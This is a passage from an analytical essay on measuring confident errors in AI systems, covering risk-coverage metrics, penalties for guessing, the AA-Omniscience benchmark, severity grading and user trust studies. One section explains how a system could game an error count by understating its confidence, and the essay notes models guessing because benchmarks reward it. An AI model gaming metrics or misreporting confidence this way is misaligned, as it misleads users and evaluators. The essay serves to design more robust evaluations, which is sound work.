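The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) gives extra weight to the most confident errors, but that weight depends only on rank and falls on a handful of cases. This makes AURC a poor guide to improvement, because a better system can score worse. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) compared two methods on a standard set of small photographs. The method with the higher accuracy and the better ranking scored worse on AURC because a few of its 446 errors were very confident. The photographs behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabeled.

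Their alternative averages F/N instead of F/K over all levels of coverage. F/N at a given threshold is the False Trust rate, so the new measure (AUGRC, with G for "generalized") is the average False Trust rate. An error in first place now has only twice the weight of one in the middle. If a is the system's accuracy, then

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2,

which improves whenever accuracy or ranking improves. It is 0.017 for C and 0.007 for D. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of computing confidence on six image datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) has since used AUGRC for language models.

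Both areas are averages again, so they don't show what happens at any one user's threshold. Coverage at a fixed error rate does. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from laboratory measurements, sets a maximum error rate and reports how many cases the system can answer within it. With a limit of 1%, D can answer 80% of cases and C can't answer any, but with a limit of 3%, both can answer 80%. The comparison depends on the limit, so it should be one that users care about. The threshold also has to work on new cases, so *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports how far the actual error rate differs from the target.

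All of these methods depend on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The best average AUROC that Khanmohammadi and colleagues found for open reasoning models was about the same as system C's.

### How a system can evade the count

A count of errors above a confidence threshold is not a proper score, because a system can lower it by understating its confidence. If an answer has a 95% chance of being right, a system that states 0.95 has a 5% chance of making a confident error, which it can avoid by stating 0.89. C could cut its False Trust rate from 2.4% to zero by stating 0.89 on the 8,000 answers where it now states 0.995. The answers would be no better, and people who stop checking at "about 90%" would probably still accept them. A developer who trains a system to lower the count may cause this unintentionally.

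One defence is to report a proper score next to the count. Moving to 0.89 would worsen C's logarithmic score from 0.215 to 0.227 and D's from 0.151 to 0.227. The deterrent is therefore weaker for C, the overconfident system, where it is needed more.

A stronger defence is to penalise unnecessary checking as well, using the user's losses that underlie the Brier score: τ for each confident error and 1 − τ for each right answer below the threshold. A system then can't gain by misreporting its confidence, because claiming confidence lowers its expected penalty only if the answer's chance of being right is above τ. With τ at 0.9, the average penalty is 0.039 for C and 0.019 for D. If C stated 0.89 on its confident answers, its penalty would rise to 0.095. The count of confident errors becomes one of the two parts of a proper score, although the score is rather coarse because it treats 0.91 and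 0.99 alike.

Evaluators can also require a minimum coverage, for example by counting the errors among each system's most confident 80% of answers, regardless of the confidence it states. Restating 0.995 as 0.89 then doesn't change the count. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what happens without such a rule. At the paper's strictest threshold, one uncalibrated image classifier was confidently wrong on only 0.055% of images but confidently right on only 6.6%, so a person would have had to review nearly all of them.

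Another weakness is that the choice of τ can reverse a ranking. With τ at 0.9, the calibrated system that gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 has a False Trust rate of 5%, about twice C's. With τ at 0.96, its rate is zero, while C's is still 2.4%. An evaluator who knows the confidence level above which users stop checking can set τ there. Otherwise, it makes sense to report results at several thresholds, as Ahmed and Abbas did, though the highest thresholds leave few errors to count and so need large samples.

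Faulty answer keys also distort this count more than they distort an average. If a key marks 1% of right answers as wrong, D's confident errors rise from 40 to about 120 and C's from 240 to about 318, so the sixfold difference shrinks to less than threefold. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an automatic grader rejected "Hazell" because the key had "James Hazell". Correcting such cases raised one model's accuracy by four percentage points and another's by three, and made both look much better calibrated. Confident errors are usually few enough for someone to check each one by hand before reporting the total.

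### Targeted recalibration

A separate count also gives developers a target. Rescaling confidence scores alone can't single out confident errors, so methods that target these errors add a second signal.

Li and colleagues use a log classifier's internal state to decide when to lower its confidence. For each of the two verdicts, normal and anomalous, they train a small network to compress and reconstruct that state, using only cases the classifier got right. If the network reconstructs a new case badly, the case is unlike the ones the classifier got right, and the method moves the confidence towards 0.5, the lowest possible value with two options, without changing the verdict. For one classifier, Confidence on Error was 0.990 originally, 0.975 after temperature scaling and 0.509 with the new method. Across 20 combinations of classifier and dataset, the new method brought it to between 0.50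 and 0.70.

A method could reach the same figures by lowering confidence in every answer, so evaluations should also measure confidence on correct answers. When Li and colleagues replaced the two networks with a single shared one, confidence on missed anomalies was almost the same, at 0.516 against 0.508, but confidence on correctly detected anomalies fell from 0.999 to 0.556. By Confidence on Error alone, the two versions look about equally good. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may worsen ECE or the Brier score, and that it needs access to the classifier's internal state and enough past errors to set its thresholds.

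Gharoun and colleagues use similar cases instead. For each new image, their method finds the 20 most similar images in a set with known labels, checks how well the classifier did on them, and uses the results to list plausible labels. If the classifier's own choice is the only label on the list, the prediction gets an ordinary recalibration. Otherwise, the method spreads the probabilities more evenly across labels so that a reviewer will see the case. It treats a prediction as certain if the entropy of its probabilities is low enough, meaning that they are concentrated on few labels.

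On photographs in 20 categories, with an entropy threshold of 0.4, ordinary recalibration left 6.72% of all predictions both certain and wrong. The targeted method left 2.38%, but ECE worsened from 1.96% to 6.46%. Gharoun and colleagues accept the worse ECE in exchange for sending doubtful cases to a person. At a stricter threshold of 0.2, however, the same classifier without any recalibration had the fewest confident errors.

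Much of the improvement also came from making fewer confident predictions. The targeted method made confident predictions for about 53% of the images, compared with 70% for ordinary recalibration. Moving the threshold for ordinary recalibration to 0.3 lowers that share to about 56% and reduces its confident errors to 3.23%. At roughly equal coverage, the second signal therefore reduces confident errors from 3.23% to 2.38%, a real gain but far smaller than the drop from 6.72%.

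## The case for penalising guesses

A count of confident errors shows developers how many mistakes users are likely to miss, but gives them little reason to prevent those mistakes if the leaderboards they compete on reward only right answers. Supporters of a third view therefore blame grading. When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally capable model that abstains when uncertain. Supporters of this view want graders to deduct points for wrong answers. They treat the choice to answer as the confidence signal, so any wrong answer is a confident error if the model could have abstained.

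### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, sets out the best-known version of the argument. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The paper traces such errors to two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare this with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. They prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on that task, provided the model is calibrated in a fairly weak sense. Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern and each has 364 wrong alternatives. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once,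 the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

A finished product doesn't have to repeat these errors. A system that answered questions from a fixed list, used a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else would never make one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, also says that a model can abstain, even though no model will ever be 100% accurate because some questions have no available answer.

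The second stage, post-training, could teach the model to abstain when it doesn't know, but developers also want high benchmark scores. Under ordinary grading, a guess with a chance q of being right earns q points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever q is above zero. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays at random will get about three right and 997 wrong, and will rank above a model that abstains on all of them. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. They conclude that extra hallucination tests will achieve little as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

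The paper supports its claim about pretraining better than its claim about post-training. It proves the pretraining result mathematically. For post-training, it gives an argument about incentives and a survey of benchmarks, but no experiment that measures how much of the guessing comes from grading.

### Confidence targets

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses w points, so an answer with a chance q of being right earns on average

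q − (1 − q)w.

This is above zero only if q is greater than w/(1 + w). For the break-even point to fall at t, the penalty has to be

w = t/(1 − t).

That gives a penalty of 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues mistakenly print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but 2 is the penalty for t = 2/3. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, gives the correct value of 3.

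Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add two conditions. First, the instructions must state the confidence target. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model will do best under some penalties and a bold one under others. If it is stated, a single model can adapt and do best under all of them, and evaluators can check whether its accuracy rises with the target. Second, existing benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, should adopt the targets, because developers try to raise their scores on them.

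The choice of target determines whether systems C and D from the earlier example get different scores. Suppose each answers only when its confidence is above t. At t = 0.5, where a wrong answer loses 1 point, both answer all 10,000 questions, get 500 wrong and score 0.90 points per question. At t = 0.9, both answer only the 8,000 questions on which their confidence is 0.995. C then scores 0.56 and D scores 0.76, because C makes 200 more errors and each one loses nine points.

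### AA-Omniscience

The most prominent benchmark that penalises guesses is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from tax to Python libraries. The model has no search tools and is told that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong, but the instructions don't include a number, as Kalai and colleagues wanted them to.

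Another model grades the answers. For example, when the correct answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. The net score gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention or a partly correct answer, averages the points over all questions and multiplies by 100. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + abstentions)

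This is how often a model gives a wrong answer among the questions it fails to get right, not the share of its answers that are wrong.

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 at its high setting tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it got about half of all questions wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8, with an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%.

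In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models hadn't changed. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that developers have inflated their results by training on the public ones.

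At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and abstained or was partly correct on the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 58.6% right and 4.6% wrong, and abstained or was partly correct on the other 37%.

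### How the ranking depends on the penalty

These shares are enough to calculate how the two models would score under other penalties. The results below are estimates because they come from rounded figures.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Matching target t | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 57 | 56 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 45 |
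| 9 | 0.9 | −130 | 17 |

The models tie at a penalty of about 0.54, equivalent to a target of 0.35. Fable 5.1 is ahead at lower penalties because it answers more questions correctly, and Gemini 4 Carbon is ahead at higher ones because it makes far fewer errors. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of the benchmark might reduce the penalty to 0.5, which would make the two models' scores roughly equal.

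The table assumes that both models would give the same answers whatever the penalty. Fable 5.1's score of −130 therefore measures the net result for someone who accepts every answer the model now gives, and for whom a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. It doesn't predict how the model would do on a benchmark with a stated target of 0.9, because Fable 5.1 might have abstained more often and lost fewer points if the instructions had mentioned a nine-point penalty.

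The hallucination rate has a different weakness, which the net score doesn't share. It can rise when a model replaces abstentions with right answers. This matters because the rate feeds into a widely used ranking, Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to 100% minus the hallucination rate, and doesn't use the net score. Suppose Fable 5.1 turned 30 of its abstentions into right answers. Accuracy would rise by one percentage point, adding 0.10 points to the index. But the same number of wrong answers would be divided by a smaller total, so the hallucination rate would rise from about 69% to 71%, subtracting 0.11 points. On these rounded figures, learning 30 more facts wouldn't raise the model's index score.

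### What the choice to answer leaves out

Under any of these penalties, a wrong answer costs the same whether the model was barely over the target or almost certain. Burns objects to this, and proposes a score that uses the probabilities a model assigns to all the options in a multiple-choice question, including "I don't know":

score = (probability of the right option − total probability of the wrong options) × (1 − probability of "I don't know")

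In Burns's example, two models each assign a 40% probability to the right option. One assigns almost all the rest to wrong options and scores −0.19, while the other assigns 39% to "I don't know" and scores +0.12. Burns tested the score on six small models and 12 benchmarks, and on half of the benchmarks every model scored below zero.

The score records more than whether a model answers or abstains, but it doesn't encourage honest confidence. Suppose a model's best answer has probability q of being right, and the model assigns probability k to "I don't know" and the rest to that answer. Its expected score is (2q − 1)(1 − k)². If q is above 0.5, this is highest when k is zero, so a model that is 51% sure does best by putting 100% on its answer. Proper scoring rules avoid this problem, but they need a numerical confidence for every answer. The main practical advantage of a confidence target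 is that it works with any benchmark that can recognise "I don't know".

### Do models respond to penalties?

Telling a model about a penalty has little effect on its own. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models with rising penalties for wrong answers and found that they kept answering. Their average scores fell well below zero on hard exams such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. An extra sentence telling them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty made almost no difference.

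The models may still have some sense of when to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that GPT-4o, when given no threshold, abstained about half the time at a confidence of 77%, more often below that and less often above it. It behaved as if it would lose about 3.3 points for a wrong answer. The difficulty is getting a model to move its threshold when the target changes.

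Training can do this, though the first attempt failed. Wu and colleagues put a target in each prompt and trained a model with the t/(1 − t) penalty, but its rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the training algorithm. For each question, the algorithm has the model write a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose half the responses in a group are right and half are wrong. The rewards are 1 and −1 with a target of 0.5, and 1 and −9 with a target of 0.9. After the subtraction and division, both pairs become 1 and −1, so the model can't learn from them that a mistake is worse at the higher target.

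He and colleagues left out the division. Very large penalties could then have dominated the training, so the team gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets. They scaled the rewards for right and wrong answers equally, so the break-even point stayed at t. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a small open model trained this way increased its abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%.

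That is good evidence that penalties can change behaviour, but 81% is still short of the 90% target. The method also helped least with obscure facts, where Kalai and colleagues expect the most hallucination. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, the model's answers fell short of the target accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for a model with ordinary training. On AA-Omniscience, the shortfall was 26 points instead of 29. The new model lost fewer points overall on both, apparently because it answered fewer questions, but the answers it did give were not much more reliable.

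There is less evidence that public leaderboards have the same effect on developers. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, and the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three times the lowest. A year later, two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates, at 4% and 11%, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had a rate of about 69%, compared with 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus a year earlier. The questions had changed, so the comparison is rough, but that can't easily explain why the two companies' rates moved in opposite directions. Google may have been responding to the benchmark, though the results don't establish that. Anthropic's newer model answers far more questions correctly than its predecessor, and is more likely to guess when it doesn't have the answer.

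### The cost of abstaining too often

A model can avoid every penalty by never answering, so a net score can rank a useless system above many useful ones. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question on the original AA-Omniscience would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36. The most cautious model tested still attempted 42% of the questions.

Abstaining also loses right answers. The averages from He and colleagues imply that, per 100 questions, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 cut wrong answers from about 26 to 10 and right answers from about 55 to 41. Avoiding 16 wrong answers therefore meant losing roughly 14 right ones, which is well worth it if the penalty for a mistake is nine points but barely worth it if the penalty is one. The trade-off was better at low targets. On competition mathematics problems, the first increases in the target removed many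 wrong answers and almost no right ones.

Scoring an abstention as zero is an assumption about the user, who then has to do the task alone. By the formula from Bansal and colleagues, if a wrong answer loses 1 point and the user's effort loses half a point, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 0.75 for someone who never makes mistakes, but whenever it is above 0.05 for someone who would be right only 30% of the time. A benchmark with a single penalty can't suit both users, and a cautious system would serve the less accurate one worse.

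### Search tools and longer tasks

Closed-book questions also exaggerate how much it matters that a model doesn't know an answer. A model with a search tool can look the answer up if it recognises that it doesn't know it. Jackson and colleagues argue that models with low hallucination rates may therefore suit work that involves searching, even if they know little. At launch, for example, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low hallucination rate, 26%, despite an accuracy of only 16%. But they also argue that a model needs some knowledge to search well, since it may otherwise misread an acronym and look up the wrong thing.

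Kalai and colleagues note that even when a model can search, ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to find a clear answer. A closed-book test can't measure how often that happens, so someone choosing a model for research with search tools needs a test that lets the model use them.

Artificial Analysis concedes in its launch article that attempts that might fail are worthwhile in some tasks, such as writing new software features. A programmer can run the code and discard what doesn't work, so a failed attempt does little harm if the tests are good. The case for penalising guesses is strongest where a wrong answer looks like a right one and nobody will test it.

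Legal documents are closer to that description. In Artificial Analysis's version of the Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal AI company Harvey, a document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This rewards leaving a doubtful claim out of an otherwise sound document. But a document that fails this test scores zero, the same as no document, so submitting an answer still carries no penalty even when the model has low confidence in all of it.

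## The case for judging errors by severity and evidence

A fixed penalty for wrong answers and a count of confident errors both treat a wrong date and an invented court ruling as equally bad. Supporters of a fourth view think evaluators should weigh each error by the harm it could do. They also think users need checkable evidence more than a confidence number.

### Grading severity

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 10,000 factual questions from eight fields, including law, biology and finance. Each answer received a severity score from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A correct answer scores 0, a wrong middle name 1, the wrong year for a major event 2, and an answer built around a wrong central claim 3. Scores of 3.5 and 4 are for fabrications, such as an invented statute. Two other language models judged each answer, and the final score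 was usually the average of their scores.

To summarise the scores, Wang borrowed a law from the study of earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm

Here N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, a sets the overall number, and b is how quickly the number falls as severity rises. Suppose two models each make 1,000 errors with a severity of 2 or more. If b is 1, 100 of those errors reach 3 and ten reach 4. If b is 0.5, about 316 reach 3 and 100 reach 4. The second model has ten times as many errors at the top of the scale, although both have the same total.

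Wang estimated b from the average severity of the errors at or above a cutoff m₀:

b = 0.434 / (average severity − m₀ + 0.25)

The 0.434 is the base-10 logarithm of e, and the 0.25 corrects for the half-point steps. If errors of severity 2 or higher average 2.2, b is 0.434/0.45, or about 0.96.

Of the 210 pairs among the 21 models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but 95% confidence intervals for b that did not overlap. Wang concludes that evaluators should report b alongside the error rate.

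### How far to trust the slope

Wang's main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 with Ministral-14B, which both got 58.6% of questions wrong. DeepSeek's lower b (0.655 against 1.122) suggests that its errors are more often severe, but the paper's counts don't show this. Both models made about 4,260 errors per million questions with a severity of 3 or more. DeepSeek made fewer errors with a severity of 2.5 or more (11,028 against 18,291 per million) and slightly fewer with a severity of 3.5 or more.

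The discrepancy comes from the cutoff, m₀, which an automatic procedure chose separately for each model. On the full set of questions, DeepSeek's slope is estimated from all 5,548 of its errors, from 0.5 upwards, while Ministral's is estimated from only the 231 errors from 2.5 upwards. With a cutoff of 1.5 for both, the published counts give nearly the same b, 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.80 for Ministral.

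The slope b can also miss a real difference between models. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-4-Maverick made almost the same number of errors, 5,323 and 5,327. Gemma made 371 with a severity of 3 or more, while Maverick made 107 with a severity of 2.5 or more. Their intervals for b still overlap, because b measures how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises above the cutoff, not how many errors reach it.

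The figure of 85 pairs depends heavily on the scoring. It comes from what Wang calls human-consensus scores. The paper mentions 186,521 of these but doesn't explain how people produced them. The largest human study it describes covers 519 answers from 15 models, which form only 105 pairs. The scores from the language-model judges give 31 pairs instead of 85, and other ways of combining those scores give 7 to 58. Using the same cutoff for every model gives 2 to 38.

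The judges were also too harsh. In a manual audit of answers they had scored at 2, a third deserved 0 or 0.5. In a pilot with 100 answers, they rated about five times as many answers severe as a human expert did. The ranking of models by b also depends on the full nine-level scale. Merging the levels into five produced a ranking that barely correlated with the original (0.16), but the human rater in the pilot could reliably distinguish only six levels.

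Wang's broader claim holds up better than b. When Wang compared the numbers of severe errors directly, 58 pairs of models with similar error rates differed significantly at a severity of 3 or more. Those numbers come from the automated judges, and one of the two judges often failed to score the smaller models' answers, which may account for part of the gap between Gemma and Maverick. But a simple table of errors at each severity level avoids the problems with the cutoff and is easier to understand. It also doesn't rely on predictions, which b made badly, since slopes fitted to easy questions predicted the number of severe errors on hard ones to within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models.

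### Wrongness and harm

ERRORQUAKE's scale measures how wrong an answer is, which can differ from how much harm it does. An invented novel would score 4, while a wrong drug dose in an otherwise accurate answer could score much lower even though it could kill someone. The top scores also depend on confidence. A 3.5 requires the model to present its invention confidently, and a 4 requires it to give no sign of uncertainty. Because the scale partly measures both severity and confidence, the results can't show that severity matters more.

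*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) graded harm directly. For 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, 29 physicians rated how much each possible action would help or hurt the patient. Following the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The overall score gives more weight to more severe errors.

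More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test the patient needed. This is a good argument against relying on confidence alone, because confidence applies to what the system has said. If the advice leaves out a test, the doctor has no doubtful statement to check.

Graders should judge severity without knowing how sure the system was, or the two measures will get mixed together, as they did in ERRORQUAKE. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), a study of radiology questions, took a similar precaution by having clinicians rate the harm of each wrong option without seeing how the models had performed or how many had agreed on it.

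### Evidence in place of confidence

A confidence number gives users no evidence to check. Sánchez proposes "receipts" instead. A receipt links a single claim to the supporting passage in a fixed file that another person can open. An ordinary citation is weaker because the model may cite a real document that doesn't support the claim.

The 41-question test of AI agents shows why this might matter. Each of six leading models answered questions about fictional documents under two conditions. In the "clean" condition, they had only the documents that contained the answer. In the "buried" condition, they had to search the whole collection. The table gives percentages based on the study's original automatic grader. The last column, calculated from the published confidence groups, is the share of all answers that were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of 90 or more.

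| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, buried | "CW", buried | Wrong at 90+, buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 82.9 | 78.9 | 9.8 | 17.9 |
| Fable 5 | 89.4 | 77.9 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4 | 80.5 | 19.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0 | 74.0 | 26.0 | 4.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 85.2 | 67.5 | 32.5 | 17.1 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 82.9 | 74.0 | 25.2 | 17.9 |

"CW" stands for "confident wrong", but the column counts wrong answers at any stated confidence. It excludes those a model had to give because its search budget had run out. Qwen3.8-Max therefore has a high CW rate, although it rarely stated high confidence when it was wrong. GPT-5.6-sol has a low CW rate because it gave 14 of its 26 wrong answers after its budget ran out.

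The confidence results also depend on the grader. With the original grader, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more. That share fell to about 50% under a provisional rescoring that accepted equivalent answers, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million".

The accuracy results are uncertain too. With so few questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of 7 to 8 points. Sánchez later found that two questions were defective. Without them, accuracy under the original grader clearly drops from clean to buried only for Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini-3.1-Pro. The study has a single company author, who also reviewed the grader himself. Its results support the modest conclusion that models still give many wrong answers with high confidence when they have to search for the evidence, but they aren't enough to rank the models.

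Sánchez's best example in support of receipts comes from writing the paper. Fable 5, which was helping with the draft, produced accurate tables of results and three false claims about the study's design, including one about what a script in the study did, all in the same tone. A single confidence number for that response couldn't have separated the tables from the false claims, but a link from each claim to its source could have. This is one incident, and the study didn't test whether receipts help people catch errors.

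*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested something similar. Fourteen people checked answers from an AI agent that had searched the web. For half the tasks they had ordinary source links, and for the other half working copies of the pages the agent had relied on, with the relevant parts highlighted. They corrected 68% of the agent's wrong answers with the highlighted pages and 61% with the links, a difference of two answers out of 28. Their confidence in their final answers rose much more clearly, from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale. Better evidence may make people surer without making them much more accurate, though a study this small could easily miss a real improvement.

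### Expected harm

The reply to both arguments is that confidence affects whether anyone catches an error, while severity determines what the error costs if nobody does. An estimate of harm needs both:

expected harm = Σ (number of errors × chance that nobody catches them × severity)

The sum runs over kinds of error, such as severe errors at high confidence. It uses the number of errors because harm can increase even when the error rate falls. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

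Systems C and D from the earlier example show why neither factor is enough on its own. Suppose that C's 240 confident errors are mild and its 260 less confident ones are severe, while D's 40 confident errors are severe and its 460 less confident ones are mild. Suppose also that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one, and that users accept every confident answer and catch every error among the rest.

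| Measure | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | 240 | 40 |
| Total severity of all errors | 240 × 1 + 260 × 24 = 6,480 | 40 × 24 + 460 × 1 = 1,420 |
| Expected harm | 240 × 1 × 1 + 260 × 0 × 24 = 240 | 40 × 1 × 24 + 460 × 0 × 1 = 960 |

D does four times as much harm as C, because users catch all of C's severe errors and none of D's. Yet D looks safer whether the evaluator counts confident errors or adds up severity.

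This result reverses, making C the more harmful system, if people miss more than about 12% of the errors in the lower group. Real checkers may well miss more than that. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught only 44% of the errors planted in AI ratings of teaching videos. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Because larger errors are easier to notice, an evaluator has to measure the chance of a miss for each kind of error rather than multiply an average chance by an average severity.

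Confidence also influences people who can read the evidence themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, with a certainty percentage and two documents they could open. Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions and the percentage in 31%. They still accepted 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, although the AI was right equally often at both levels. Overall, they accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts.

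### The time it takes to check

Evidence helps only if people have time to look at it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared chatbots and found that users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform. In *PaperTrail* (2026), Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues gave 26 researchers a tool that matched each claim in an AI's answer to evidence in scientific papers. The researchers trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary citations, but they relied on its text just as much when editing it, partly because of time pressure.

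Even with highlighted pages, participants in Zhang and colleagues' study took about 130 seconds to reach a correct answer, compared with 168 seconds using source links. At 130 seconds each, checking system D's 8,000 confident answers would take about 289 hours. If checkers caught 68% of the errors, they would find 27 of the 40, or one every 10 to 11 hours. The same checking would find an error about every 14 minutes among D's 2,000 less confident answers. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors, so checkers would probably find even fewer among the confident answers.

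Confidence therefore helps reviewers decide where to look first, but not how to choose among 8,000 answers with the same confidence. Severity can help them choose, provided that someone estimates the stakes from the question before knowing whether the answer is right. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025) estimates the stakes of medical questions with simple keyword rules, such as looking for drug names and doses, and counts confident errors in the high-stakes categories separately. The rules are crude, but applying them doesn't require an expert to read each answer.

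Weighting errors by their stakes can greatly change how much a person should check. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) sorted questions about medical images into three levels of potential harm and gave errors weights of 1, 3 and 9. On one dataset, with a maximum weighted error rate of 20%, this roughly halved the share of the workload that users could accept unchecked. On another, the share rose slightly. The ranking of the methods for estimating confidence hardly changed on either dataset. If a tenth of D's confident answers concerned high-stakes questions, checking only those would take about 29 hours instead of 289.

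## Do confident errors lose trust or win it?

How much people trust a system affects whether they catch its confident errors. Experiments have found seemingly conflicting effects of these errors on trust. In some, a few confident errors made people wary of the system for the rest of the session. In others, people followed wrong answers and felt surer of themselves afterwards. Whether participants learned that the answers were wrong explains most of the conflict.

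Trust is what people say or feel about a system, and reliance is what they do with its answers. One can change without the other. The researchers who tried the PaperTrail tool, for example, trusted the AI less but used its text just as much.

### When people learn that an answer was wrong

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied trust with a 60-round betting game. In each round, players saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and the AI's stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then found out whether they had won or lost. The questions had fictional premises, so players couldn't know the answers or look them up, and the stated confidence was their main clue.

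In ordinary rounds the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. A player who accepted every answer with a confidence of 45% or more and rejected the rest would judge about 91% of rounds correctly. The control group, which played only ordinary rounds, judged 89% correctly. A second group played ten ordinary rounds, then five in which the AI was wrong with a confidence of at least 70%, then 45 more ordinary rounds.

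The five confident errors had a lasting effect. Players who had seen them bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and judged 78% of rounds correctly. After the errors, they gained 4.0 cents per round, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group. A third group, which instead saw five right answers with very low confidence, gained 4.2 cents per round. Underconfidence cost players almost as much money as overconfidence, although it lowered their bets less.

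The 78% figure may be too low. Wins and losses were symmetrical, so someone who bet 5 cents every time and judged 78% of rounds correctly would gain only 2.8 cents per round. Larger bets on the correct judgements could explain part of the difference, but the paper's table of results by number of errors gives 86% to 90% for players who saw five errors. The drop in bets is better supported, because a separate analysis compared each player's bets before and after the errors and found a fall of 1.4 cents.

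Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. The gains below are counted from round 19, by which time the errors had ended for every group.

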